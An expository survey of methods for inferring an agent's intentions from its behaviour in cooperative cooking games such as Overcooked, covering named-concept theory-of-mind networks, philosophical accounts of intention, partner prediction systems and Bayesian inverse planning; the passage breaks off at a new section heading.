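# Concept-based methods for inferring an agent's intentions from its behaviour

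## Inferring intentions with named concepts

Intention inference is the task of working out from an agent's behaviour what it is currently set on doing or bringing about. Machines that share a task with people or other programs need some version of this ability, because a good move for one partner often depends on what the other is about to do. In the concept-based approach, researchers write a fixed list of possible intentions for one environment, give each a plain name such as "put an onion in the pot", and train a network to predict which of them an agent has at a given moment. The system that watches is called the observer, and the agent it watches, which may be a program or a person, is called the observed agent.

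Much of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid, where the only objects are onions, dishes and soups. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, and they try to earn as many points as they can in 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", which has an effect that depends on the tile in front of the cook. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) adds the rule that a cook can carry only one item at a time. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention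 Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), the pot starts cooking automatically when the third onion goes in, and two cooks who try to move to the same square both stay where they are.

Suppose the kitchen has two pots along its top wall. The left pot holds two onions and the right pot is empty. One cook has taken an onion from the dispenser and is walking up the room, and the empty-handed partner must decide what to fetch. If the onion is going into the left pot, that pot will start cooking and the partner should get a dish. If it is going into the right pot, the left pot still needs an onion and the partner should bring one. Or the cook may mean to leave the onion on a counter for the partner to pick up, which is a good way to play in Counter Circuit, one of the standard layouts. A wrong guess wastes time, since a partner who brings a spare onion to a full pot has to put it down somewhere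 before picking up a dish.

Carroll and colleagues describe a failure of this sort. A human player stands near the dish dispenser and a finished soup, while a program faces a pot that is not yet full. Given the layout, the best plan is for the human to add the missing onion and the program to serve the soup, but the human is clearly going for a dish. A program that assumes its partner will play optimally predicts that the human will turn round, so it keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser, and both end up doing the same job. The results of their experiments fit this account. Programs trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but far worse with a stand-in for a human, a model that imitated recorded human games. Programs trained with a separate model of human play did better with that stand-in, and the same pattern appeared, less strongly, with real people.

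An agent receives observations and chooses actions. The state is the whole situation, including every pot and both cooks in Overcooked, and an observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. In Overcooked v2, a later version that appears in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), a cook sees only a square around itself, 2R + 1 tiles on each side, so with R = 2 a pot three tiles away is out of view. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from its observations, usually by giving each action a probability. The probability that the agent takes action a when it observes o is written π(a | o).

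The human model of Carroll and colleagues is a classifier, a program that takes an input and gives a probability to each of a fixed set of categories. Its input is an encoding of the kitchen, and its categories are the six actions. In training, the loss for each recorded move is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that move. The loss is about 0.36 when p is 0.7 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1, so reducing the loss shifts probability towards the moves people make.

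Such a model could predict the cook's next step correctly without helping the partner work out which pot the cook is heading for, because "up" is the correct step towards either pot. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* provides more information by predicting several steps at once and showing them as arrows on a person's screen. In its example, the arrows run right, right, up, from which the person may infer that the other cook is heading for the top-left pot. With a named intention, the screen would show "onion into the top-left pot", and the person wouldn't have to infer it.

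### Action, intention, goal and belief

Philosophers have long studied the difference between the cook's next step and what the cook is up to. Bratman (1984) argued in *Two Faces of Intention* that people settle in advance on what they will do, and that these plans coordinate their activities over time and with other people's in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs do not. On this account, intentions are a distinct kind of mental state and are typically parts of such plans. A rational person's intentions must be consistent with each other, but their desires need not be. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but he cannot rationally intend both. Similarly, the cook with one onion can want both pots full but can intend this onion for only one of them. Inferring an intention is useful largely because a partner who gets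 it right can rule out the alternatives.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned this way of thinking into a software design, the belief-desire-intention scheme, and applied it to an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its objectives, some of which may be incompatible. Intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. Storing that choice separately lets the agent stick to it and reconsider only when something significant changes. The agent thus avoids both spending its time deliberating while the world changes and continuing with a plan that no longer works.

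In the cook's case, the action is one step up, and the intention is to put this onion in the left pot. The goal, which is the outcome for which an agent forms its intentions, is a served soup. The cook's belief is that the left pot holds two onions.

Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. The same step up would also serve an intention to fill the right pot. If someone has filled the left pot out of the cook's sight, the cook's belief is false, but the cook still has the intention, even though it is now useless. Goals can also vary while the intention stays the same, and researchers sometimes vary them deliberately. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) studied cooperation with partners that a program has never met in training and cannot learn from further. To get a varied set of practice partners,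 they gave each one random extra rewards or penalties for events such as putting an onion in a pot or dropping an item on a counter. A cook with a bonus for putting onions in pots has a reason to make the trip that is unrelated to serving soup.

Neither philosophers nor computer scientists agree on how these attitudes fit together. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) analyses intention in terms of when an agent may drop its goals. A survey of theories of agency, in its entry *Rao and Georgeff*, notes that Cohen and Levesque define intention using only beliefs and goals, whereas Rao and Georgeff treat intention as basic. Some philosophers deny that intention is a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a view, going back to Elizabeth Anscombe, that to intend to do something is already to be in the process of doing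 it.

Bratman also describes a case that poses a problem for inferring intentions from behaviour. A player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each, knowing that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. He hits one intentionally, through skill and because he was trying to. But if he intended to hit that target, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the other, and it would be irrational to intend both when he knows he can't hit both. Trying for each is reasonable, so Bratman concludes that he had neither intention. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this multiplies intention-like states, and that the demand for consistency might not apply in such cases. An agent can therefore steer towards an outcome skilfully and on purpose while it remains open whether the agent intends to reach it.

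### A theory of mind without names

Psychologists call the ability to represent other people's desires, beliefs and intentions a theory of mind. Earlier attempts to give machines a similar ability mostly relied on hand-made models, which treated the observed agent as a more or less rational planner and inferred its mental states from its behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a network to learn how to model agents from their behaviour. It is the best-known early theory-of-mind network, which is a network that predicts another agent's mental states or actions from observations of it.

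It has three parts. A character net takes past episodes of an agent's behaviour, turns each one into a short list of numbers, and adds the lists together to summarise what this particular agent is like. A mental-state net takes that summary and the current episode so far, and produces a second list of numbers for the agent's present condition. A prediction net takes both lists and the current state, and outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, which object it will consume, and where it will spend its time. The observer had a full view of the grid and every move, but no access to the agent's rewards, policy or internal parameters.

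The agents moved through simple mazes with objects to collect, and each agent had a favourite object. After one past episode of an agent's behaviour, the network could make sensible predictions about which object the agent would go for in a maze new to both. In a harder test, which concerned false beliefs, objects sometimes swapped places. The swap was always visible to the network, but visible to the agent only at close range. The network correctly predicted that an agent that had not seen the swap would carry on towards the old location. However, it treated the limit of the agent's vision as less sharp than it was, so distant swaps still had some influence on its predictions. In the kitchen example, such a network might well predict that the cook will walk to a pot that someone has filled without the cook seeing.

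Such a network would not contain a variable called "believes the left pot holds two onions". For the more varied agents, the character summary needed eight numbers, and Rabinowitz and colleagues found it hard to make out any structure in them. The structure became clearer when they added a training penalty on the amount of information in the summary. Two of the eight numbers now separated the types of agent, two separated the favourite objects, and the other four carried no information. One cluster also split in a way the researchers had not known about. When they compared the predictions for the two halves, they found that one group of agents followed the walls of the maze clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The network had learned a real distinction, but people had to name it afterwards.

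In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues named the concepts before training. They trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained the observer to predict those reports, so the observer's output had a fixed, readable meaning. They doubted that the method would scale in this form, because it needs access to the agents' beliefs during training and a network cannot be trained to predict beliefs about every aspect of the world, so someone has to choose which beliefs to include.

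### What naming adds and what it costs

Ni and colleagues use named concepts to represent intentions. A concept is a variable that has a human-readable name and whose value a network predicts. An intention concept names one possible intention in one environment, and the full list for an environment is its concept set. The concept set for Overcooked starts from eleven uses of the interact button, including taking an onion from the pile, dropping an onion in a pot, dropping a plate on a counter and delivering a dish. Ni and colleagues then distinguish up to four tiles of each kind, so that the left pot and the right pot count as different destinations, which brings the set to 44 concepts. The network gives each concept its own probability and learns from labels that Ni and colleagues take from what the cook goes on to do.

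For the cook with the onion, the output might be (using invented numbers) 0.85 for "onion into the left pot", 0.10 for "onion into the right pot" and close to zero for nearly everything else. A person can read this without studying the network, and can check the prediction by seeing where the onion ends up a few steps later. Over many games, they can also check whether predictions of 0.85 come true about 85 per cent of the time. Someone who knows that this cook always looks after the right pot can correct the figure by hand. None of this is possible with eight unlabelled numbers, at least until someone has found out what they stand for.

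Correcting a figure changes the partner's behaviour only if that behaviour depends on the figure, and a network with other routes from input to output might behave as before. A concept bottleneck removes those other routes by making all information pass through a layer of predicted concepts before it reaches the output. In a trained network that wasn't designed around concepts, researchers can look for a concept activation vector, the direction in the network's internal activation space that separates examples of a concept from other examples.

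Someone must write the list of concepts, and write a new one for each environment. This is easy in a kitchen because the interact button has a limited number of uses, but the list can still be too coarse. If it has a single entry for "onion into a pot", the partner cannot tell whether to fetch a dish or an onion, even if the network's predictions are always right. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that an underspecified set can lump different strategies together. To measure the effect, they compared the 44 concepts with sets of eleven and six and with the six basic moves. Average scores over seven layouts were similar, though the finer sets scored somewhat higher than the coarser ones, and named intentions scored higher than basic moves.

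That is reassuring about scores in Overcooked, but it should give little reassurance about other uses. Their system uses the predictions only to choose among a few policies that it has already learned, and a rough description of the partner may be enough for that. A person who wants to know which pot the onion is going into needs the finer list, regardless of the scores. Even a very fine list leaves out distinctions that its writers never thought of, such as the one between clockwise and anticlockwise wall-followers.

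Researchers also differ over what a name like "onion into the left pot" stands for. It may be the next high-level action the cook will complete, or a hidden goal that explains a whole series of actions. Some researchers build the variable into the agent, so that the cook's decisions depend on it, while others search for it as a pattern in the activations of a trained network. For all four views, researchers dispute whether the output under a name means what a reader takes the name to mean, since a number labelled "left pot" may also carry other information. They also dispute whether behaviour can identify a goal at all, since several different goals would lead the cook to carry the same onion up the room.

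## Intention as the next high-level action

On the simplest view, an intention is the next thing the cook will do with an object. A cook has the intention "onion into the left pot" if their next use of the interact button will put an onion in that pot. Ni and colleagues define their intention concepts this way, and their system is the best available argument for the view.

The definition gives a useful level of detail. In Overcooked, objects move only when a player interacts with something, and the steps in between are largely interchangeable, since a cook can often walk round a counter either way. The next interaction is therefore close to the coarsest description of the near future from which the other cook can still work out what to fetch. The definition also requires only behaviour, so it applies equally to people and to programs whose rewards and internal workings are unknown. The correct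 answers can be read from a recording of the game, so agents don't have to report their intentions. Rabinowitz and colleagues, by contrast, had to train their agents to report beliefs before an observer could learn to predict named beliefs.

### Labels from recorded play

While a practice game runs, the simulator logs every use of the interact button and what it achieved. After the game, a labelling program goes through the time steps one by one. From each step it looks forward to the observed agent's next interaction, and makes that interaction the step's concept label. Every step of a walk therefore gets the label of the action that ends the walk. In an invented game of seven steps, the labels would come out like this:

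| Step | What the cook does | Concept label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves left | onion from the pile |
| 2 | interacts and takes an onion | onion from the pile |
| 3 | moves up | onion into the left pot |
| 4 | moves up | onion into the left pot |
| 5 | interacts and drops the onion in the left pot | onion into the left pot |
| 6 | moves right | none |
| 7 | moves down as the game ends | none |

I_t is a vector with one entry per concept. An entry is 1 if the agent performs that interaction at step t and 0 otherwise. The label is c_t = I_(t_next), where t_next is the first step at or after t at which the agent performs one of these interactions. The agent performs none from step 6 onwards, so every concept is labelled 0 at steps 6 and 7.

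There are eleven types of interaction. A cook can take an onion or a plate from its pile, take a finished soup from a pot, or pick up an onion, a plate or a filled dish from a counter. A cook can also drop an onion in a pot, put down an onion, a plate or a filled dish on a counter, or deliver a dish. Each type can happen in up to four places, which gives the 44 concepts. In a kitchen with two pots, two of the four concepts for dropping an onion in a pot would presumably go unused.

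A kitchen has many counters, and it rarely matters which one a cook uses. Ni and colleagues therefore group all counters together except the empty ones in the middle of a layout, which they treat as separate places. This distinction matters in four of their layouts. So even when labels need no manual annotation, someone still has to decide which differences in location count as different intentions.

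### Training the network

The theory-of-mind network receives everything the observer has seen so far from its own position in the kitchen. It is a recurrent network, which reads observations one at a time and carries a memory forward. The memory matters most when the observer sees only part of the kitchen, since the cook may have picked something up before walking out of view.

At each step the network gives every concept i a probability ĉ[i], and training compares it with the label c[i], which is 1 or 0. The loss is the binary cross-entropy:

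L = −Σ_i ( c[i] ln ĉ[i] + (1 − c[i]) ln(1 − ĉ[i]) )

Training averages this loss over steps and games. Ni and colleagues print the equation without the minus sign, which must be a mistake, because minimising it would then push each prediction towards the wrong answer. With the minus sign, a prediction of 0.85 gives a loss of about 0.16 if the concept's label is 1 and about 1.90 if it is 0.

This loss is lowest, on average, when each probability equals the share of similar histories in which that interaction came next. If cooks who walk up the room with an onion go to each pot equally often, the network should give each pot about 0.5, then move towards 1 for one pot and 0 for the other as the cook turns. If this cook has always gone to the right-hand pot before, a network with a memory can favour that pot sooner. The network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each concept, so the 44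 probabilities need not add up to 1.

### Choosing a policy for a stranger

Ni and colleagues built the network for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without further training. The partner is the observed agent, and the program that must adapt to it is the observer.

Zero-shot coordination is hard because programs that learn together develop private conventions. A toy game in the same paper isolates the problem. Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four letters. Bob sees only the letter and guesses the number, winning a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. Either player can bail out of a round for zero points, and Bob learns the true number after each of the 16 rounds. Each pair that trains together invents its own code, and there are 24 codes that give every number a different letter. If all 24 are equally likely,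 Bob loses half a point on average by guessing in the first round. He could bail out every time to avoid losing points, or he could watch for a few rounds, work out most of the code, and score in the rest.

The usual remedy is to train one policy, called a best response, with a varied pool of practice partners. Ni and colleagues argue that such a policy tends to settle on a compromise that works fairly well with every partner without adapting to any of them. In the toy game, a single best response kept up with their method when the pool of Alices was small but fell behind as the pool grew.

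Their alternative is to train several specialists and choose between them during play. To decide which partners can share a specialist, they use cross-play, which means swapping members between pairs that trained separately. If J is a team's average score, the similarity of pairs A and B is

s(A, B) = [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ] / [ J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂) ]

Suppose the members of pair A score 200 together and those of pair B score 160, while the two mixed teams score 90 and 110. The similarity is (90 + 110)/(200 + 160), or about 0.56. A clustering algorithm groups pairs with high mutual similarity and determines the number of groups automatically. In the Large Room layout, it sorted ten pairs into three groups. Partners in the same cluster are compatible, though they may not move alike, and the choice of response depends on compatibility rather than similar movement. Ni and colleagues then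 train one best-response policy for each cluster.

They also train one theory-of-mind network for each cluster, on games with that cluster's partners, and a global network on games with all of them. During play with a stranger, each network predicts the stranger's next interaction. A cluster's network predicts as if the stranger belonged to that cluster. The global network was trained on every kind of partner, so it has to infer from the game so far what this one is likely to do. The observer picks the cluster whose network's predictions best match the global network's.

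The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a cluster's network gives a concept probability p and the global network gives it q, the divergence for that concept is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they differ more. The observer sums it over all concepts and all steps so far and chooses the intention with the smallest total.

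For example, suppose a step has two concepts, "onion into the left pot" and "onion into the right pot". The global network gives them 0.7 and 0.2, cluster A's network gives 0.8 and 0.1, and cluster B's gives 0.3 and 0.6. For A, the left pot contributes 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), about 0.026, and the right pot contributes about 0.037, for a total of about 0.06. For B, the contributions are about 0.34 and 0.38, for a total of about 0.72. The observer therefore plays the policy trained for cluster A, which has the lower total. It repeats the calculation at every step. At the start of a game it has no evidence, so it picks a policy at random.

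The partner's actual interactions affect this sum only through the observations that all the networks receive. An observer could instead score each cluster's network on how well it predicted what the partner went on to do. The rule also cannot reject every cluster, so a stranger unlike any practice partner still gets the specialist with the smallest total, however large that total is.

### Scores in the kitchen

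Ni and colleagues tested the system on seven Overcooked layouts, once with the whole kitchen in view and once with only part of it. For the main comparison they trained ten agents for the practice pool and ten more as strangers. They compared their method with four others and with a ceiling, the policy that had trained alongside the stranger:

- a policy drawn at random from the pool
- a single best response to the whole pool
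- CEM, which uses a cross-entropy measure to pick a policy from the pool
- CBPR, which picks a specialist by updating its beliefs about the partner during the game

Their method had a higher average score than any of the four in both settings. It matched or beat the single best response on six of the seven layouts with full view and on all seven with partial view. Random choice did much worse.

The comparison with CBPR is the most informative about intention inference, because CBPR also chooses among specialists but does so differently. The result is less clear than the averages suggest, because CBPR took the same action as the policy that had trained with the stranger more often than Ni and colleagues' own method did. The single best response is a weaker control, because the specialists differ from it in number as well as in their use of predicted intentions, and they may have had more training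 in total.

Scores fell when Ni and colleagues removed either the clustering or the adaptive choice. Changing the number of clusters between two and five made little difference, with scaled scores staying around 0.7 to 0.8. On Counter Circuit, the hardest layout, they varied the pool from 5 to 75 agents and tested with 25 strangers. Larger pools improved both their method and the single best response, but improved their method more.

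The strangers in these tests were all programs that Ni and colleagues trained the same way as the practice partners, but with different random rewards. A person may differ from the practice partners in ways that new random rewards would not produce.

### What the names contribute

Ni and colleagues found similar average scores for their four concept sets, which range from 44 named intentions to the six primitive actions, and they take this as a sign of robustness. But the result also casts doubt on the value of named intentions for this task. If "up" and "interact" work nearly as well as "onion into the left pot", the observer can pick a good specialist without predicting anything most people would call an intention.

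This is because the selection rule only compares columns of numbers, so shuffling the names of the 44 concepts would not change the sum of divergences. The choice depends on whether two networks predict the same pattern of events, and primitive actions also form a pattern. A cook who mostly tends pots moves differently from one who mostly delivers soup, and even a faint difference adds up over a few hundred steps.

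Another experiment by Ni and colleagues supports this reading. They limited the sum to the most recent steps, with windows from 1 to 400 steps, and found that longer windows generally gave better scores. Old predictions should be of little use if the observer is responding to the partner's current intention. They help because the system is identifying what kind of partner it has, and these partners keep the same policy throughout a game. Ni and colleagues note that a long window could be a handicap with a person who changed strategy halfway through. Choosing a specialist less often also lowered scores, so quick changes still have some value, probably because the first choice is random and the observer needs to correct it.

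Ni and colleagues report no figure for how often their network names the right next interaction, and no experiment in which a person relied on its output. Both are needed to test legibility, meaning whether the named intentions help a person who reads them.

### Changes of mind and slips

Ni and colleagues state two assumptions behind their labels: that agents do not change their minds in the middle of a high-level action, and that they control the game well enough to do what they intend.

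Suppose the cook sets off for the left pot, but after four steps someone else fills it, so the cook turns and puts the onion in the right pot. The labelling program searches forward from the first step for the next high-level action and labels the whole walk "onion into the right pot". That label is wrong for the first four steps, when the cook intended to use the left pot. On Bratman's account, an intention is a commitment that a person can later give up, so the cook's abandoned plan was still an intention. It doesn't count as one on the next-action view, because the cook never put the onion in the left pot.

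This error affects what the probabilities mean. Suppose 100 cooks each carry an onion towards the left pot, intending to put it in, and 20 find the pot full and turn away. A well-trained network should learn to predict the left pot with probability 0.8 early in the walk. That number reflects uncertainty about the outcome, since all 100 cooks had the same intention, but a reader might take it as uncertainty about the intention. The observer can cause the same problem by filling the pot itself.

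Slips also produce wrong labels. If a player facing a counter presses the button one tile too early, the onion ends up there, and the whole approach gets the label "onion on the counter". A milder problem occurs at the end of the game, when a player still hurrying to the serving counter as time runs out gets no intention label at all.

How much this matters depends on the observed agent. For the programs in these experiments, there is rarely a need to distinguish what they meant to do from what they did, and a forecast of what will happen may be more useful for choosing a specialist than a record of abandoned plans. People hesitate, make mistakes and respond to each other, so the labels are likely to be less accurate for them. The strongest case for treating an intention as the next high-level action therefore comes from agents whose intentions differ least from their next actions.

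### Predicting the partner without named intentions

Named intentions and primitive actions have similar scores, which raises the question of how well an observer can do without named intentions. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, PIP, that does well without them in settings where the partner keeps walking out of view. Despite the paper's title, PIP predicts which buttons the partner will press and where the partner is, rather than a named intention.

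PIP makes two predictions about the partner's actions. The short-range prediction covers the next nine steps, with each step weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the partner is about to go up three times, interact once and go down five times, the correct output is about 0.44 for "up", 0.12 for "interact" and 0.44 for "down". This output would be the same whether the partner was putting an onion in a pot or taking a plate off a counter. The long-range prediction runs from the tenth step to the end of the game. Its weights shrink more slowly, by a factor of 0.97 per step, so it describes the partner's general habits.

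For location, PIP divides the map into squares of two tiles by two and predicts which square the partner is in now and will be in after 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The training target blends the partner's true position with the places it could have reached since the observer last saw it, so PIP does not learn to be certain of a position the observer could not have determined. PIP predicts actions and places separately and never combines them into a concept such as "onion into the left pot".

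A separate part of the system, with its own memory, makes these predictions and passes a summary to the part that chooses moves. PIP also has better practice partners, created by a generative model that learns to imitate recorded partners. During training, the generative model learns from a second model that sees what both agents can see.

The main tests used Burrito-PO, a cooking game in which each agent sees a window of seven tiles by seven. Yang and colleagues paired each system with 12 programs it had not met. The closest relatives of PIP were GAMMA, which trains with partners from a generative model, and GOAT, which also searches for invented partners that the program handles badly. Mean scores, with standard errors, were:

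| Layout | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 163.3 ± 10.6 | 165.5 ± 10.6 | 249.0 ± 12.2 |
| Hallway | 57.7 ± 3.3 | 61.5 ± 5.1 | 78.1 ± 5.3 |
| Forced Coordination | 19.8 ± 5.3 | 19.0 ± 5.3 | 25.4 ± 8.9 |
| Ring | 48.5 ± 5.6 | 77.3 ± 5.9 | 125.8 ± 5.6 |

The gains on Open and Ring are large. The lead on Forced Coordination is only weak evidence that PIP is better, since another method, ERS, scored 24.0 and the errors overlap. PIP also came first in a mining game and on a partial-view version of Overcooked, where it scored 402 against 350 for GAMMA and 326 for GOAT. In a study, 66 people each played one game with each of these three systems. The average score was 476 with PIP, 370 with GOAT and 356 with GAMMA, and PIP was the favourite partner of 48 people.

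Yang and colleagues tested the system's components separately on the Open layout. GAMMA scored 163, and the improved practice partners alone raised this to 182. Adding action predictions then raised the score to 211, adding location predictions instead raised it to 213, and adding both raised it to 249. With both kinds of prediction but the old practice partners, the score was only 183. So the predictions helped more with the improved practice partners, and predicting the partner's location helped about as much as predicting its actions.

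However, predicting the partner is not enough on its own. When Yang and colleagues added simple predictions of the partner's action and future location to GAMMA, its score fell from 163 to 89. Enlarging GAMMA to roughly the size of PIP didn't help either. The added action predictions differed from PIP's, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that much depends on how a system uses its predictions. PIP keeps its predictions in a separate memory that training for reward cannot change. Yang and colleagues also tested PIP with the summary it passes to its move-chooser blanked out. Performance fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view, as expected if the predictions stand in for missing observations.

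PIP doesn't infer what the partner intends, so it doesn't need the two assumptions about changes of mind and slips. But a person who reads that the partner will go up with probability 0.44 still has to guess why. PIP's training labels are also generated automatically only in a simulator. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since records of a partner's future actions and positions may be hard or costly to obtain elsewhere. Next-interaction labels have the same drawback, because in a real kitchen there is no log of who put which onion in which pot.

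*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CECP, a system that uses no record of the partner's actions or intentions. It learns to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen and the move it has just made. Since the next state depends partly on the partner's move, good predictions require some anticipation of that move. The trained system predicted the movements of other programs well above chance, and its scores with unfamiliar partners fell when the researchers removed the prediction task.

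CECP also learns in many randomly generated kitchens, and it scored higher than competing methods on 100 layouts not used in its training. Ni and colleagues instead train their networks separately for each layout.

### A rule tree for the partner's current skill

Another approach keeps the names but drops the neural network. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), a different team from CECP's, had a large language model write the observer's rules in advance as a set of if-then branches. During play, ordinary program code follows these rules without the language model.

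One set of branches infers which of six skills the partner is carrying out: picking up an onion, putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish, filling a dish with soup, delivering soup, or placing an object on a counter. The rules use what the partner is holding, which skill it last completed, and the state of the pots. For example, they infer that a partner holding an onion is about to put it in a pot and that a partner holding a dish is about to fill it. A second set of branches then chooses the observer's own action and can take the inferred skill into account.

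After a practice game, the language model reads a record of the game, including the wrong inferences about the partner, and rewrites one branch at a time. Those inferences can be checked automatically because the simulator logs each completed interaction, as it does for Ni and colleagues. In one example from the Cramped Room layout, the first version always predicted that an empty-handed partner would fetch an onion. The repaired version predicts that the partner will fetch a dish if a soup is ready and no pot needs onions. With this repair and two to the observer's own actions, the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7.

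A reader can follow the steps from what the partner is holding to the inferred skill and the response, which the 44 probabilities of a recurrent network do not allow. The reader can also see what the rules miss. They ignore location, so for the cook with the onion they infer "put onion in pot" without specifying which pot. In the tree for Cramped Room, no branch infers that the partner will place something on a counter, although that is one of the six skills, so the tree would always mislabel a cook who meant to leave the onion there. The tree also gives a single answer with no probability, so its output does not show when an inference is uncertain.

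When its partners were programs, the full system outscored eight other methods in eight of ten combinations of layout and starting role. Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. In one, the language model still wrote the partner rules first, but the observer's actions did not depend on what those rules inferred. The other had no partner rules. Averaged over the ten combinations, the full version scored 153.6, the version that ignored its inferences 155.0, and the version without partner rules 145.1. Writing the partner rules first thus helped the language model write better rules for the observer's actions, but using the inferred skill during play did not raise the average score further. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explicit inference may be less reliable when a partner's actions are hard to interpret.

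The result was different in a study with 20 volunteers, where the full version had the highest average score on all five layouts, though not every difference was statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence among these systems that acting on a named intention helps a human partner, but the study was small.

These approaches appear not to have been tested head to head. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compare their system with that of Ni and colleagues, and the published scores cannot show which approach is best because the test conditions differ. All three groups use a layout called Counter Circuit, but Yang and colleagues use a version with tomatoes, three recipes and a five-by-five-tile view, where PIP scores about 402. The rule tree scores about 117 in the onion-only version, with different partners.

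## Intention as a hidden goal

On the hidden-goal view, an intention is an end that the agent is currently pursuing. The observer cannot see the intention, but can infer it from the movements it causes, using a model of how agents act. Suppose a cook carries an onion towards the left pot, finds it full and uses the right one instead. A next-interaction label records only the right pot, but on the hidden-goal view the cook intended to use the left pot first and then the right. Even though the onion never reaches the left pot, the cook's initial path is evidence of the first intention if a cook who wanted the left pot would take that path and one who wanted the right pot would not.

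Knowing an agent's goal also helps predict its behaviour in situations that nobody has recorded. If a partner blocks the direct route to the left pot, a cook who wants to reach that pot will go round, and an observer that can plan routes can predict the detour without having seen one. People also tend to explain their actions by their purpose. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chef who is asked why there is a pot on the hob. The chef will mention the pasta they want to make, rather than the fact that the pot was full of water.

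The inferred goal depends on the observer's model of how agents act. If the model is poor, the observer can become very confident of a goal that the agent never had.

### Inverse planning

Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning goes from actions to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. The second is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way, which a planner computes. The likelihood of an action a usually grows with exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) measures how well the action serves the goal and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions.

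Suppose the cook stands midway between the two pots, three steps from each, and can go left or right. Let Q be minus the number of steps remaining to the desired pot after a move. A step left leaves two steps to the left pot and four to the right one. With β = 1, a cook who wants the left pot steps left with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.88, and a cook who wants the right pot does so with probability 0.12. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, one step left raises the probability of the left pot to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. With β = 0.1, the first step raises it only to 0.55, because the cook is almost as likely to step away from the desired pot as toward it.

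Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, used this inference in a cooking game they built, where cooks chop vegetables and assemble salads. Their program, Bayesian Delegation, treats an intention as a sub-task, such as bringing the unchopped tomato to the knife. It infers the sub-tasks of the whole team jointly. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four possibilities, since the cooks can split the work in two ways or share either sub-task. The program rules out sub-tasks whose ingredients are not ready, gives quicker ones a higher prior, and updates the probabilities after every step. It then plans its own move based on the most probable division of labour. Because the sub-tasks have plain names, a person can look up the probabilities the program had assigned to them when it made a move.

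Its beliefs reset whenever someone finishes a sub-task or a new one becomes possible. If somebody else fills the left-hand pot, a cook's earlier steps towards it no longer count as evidence of what the cook intends. But if the cook changes their mind for some other reason, the beliefs don't reset, and those steps still count as evidence against the right-hand pot being the goal.

Pairs of these programs finished their recipes in 35.3 steps on average, over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. A version with the same prior that never updated its beliefs took 37.6, so inferring intentions from behaviour saved two cooks only about two steps. A version that updated from a flat prior took 50.4. With three cooks, updating saved more, cutting the average from 41.3 steps to 34.5. It was especially useful where the cooks had to agree on an order of work. For example, a salad can be assembled in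 three ways, and in a kitchen completely divided by counters, neither cook can make one alone. Programs that didn't update often got stuck there, with one holding a plate, the other holding the lettuce, and neither putting anything down.

The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar partners. When Wang and colleagues paired each program with the others in the study, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps, compared with 48.8 for the version with a flat prior and 50.0 for the version without updating. The standard errors were nearly 0.8.

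In another experiment, 45 people watched six scenes of two cooks at work and rated how likely each sub-task was. Bayesian Delegation's probabilities matched their ratings better than those of the four alternatives, without being fitted to human data. This suggests that people infer intentions in a similar way. It is weaker evidence that the inferences are correct, since people can also misjudge what a cook intends.

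Inverse planning takes a lot of computation, because the planner must work out how good each action would be for each candidate goal. In conference slides, Yang, Anderson and colleagues (2021), who are not the team behind PIP, note that the number of paths to consider for each mental state grows exponentially. Their example is a search-and-rescue task in the video game Minecraft. Another team used the same task to train a network that makes the inference without planning for every goal each time.

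### Beliefs, places and routes

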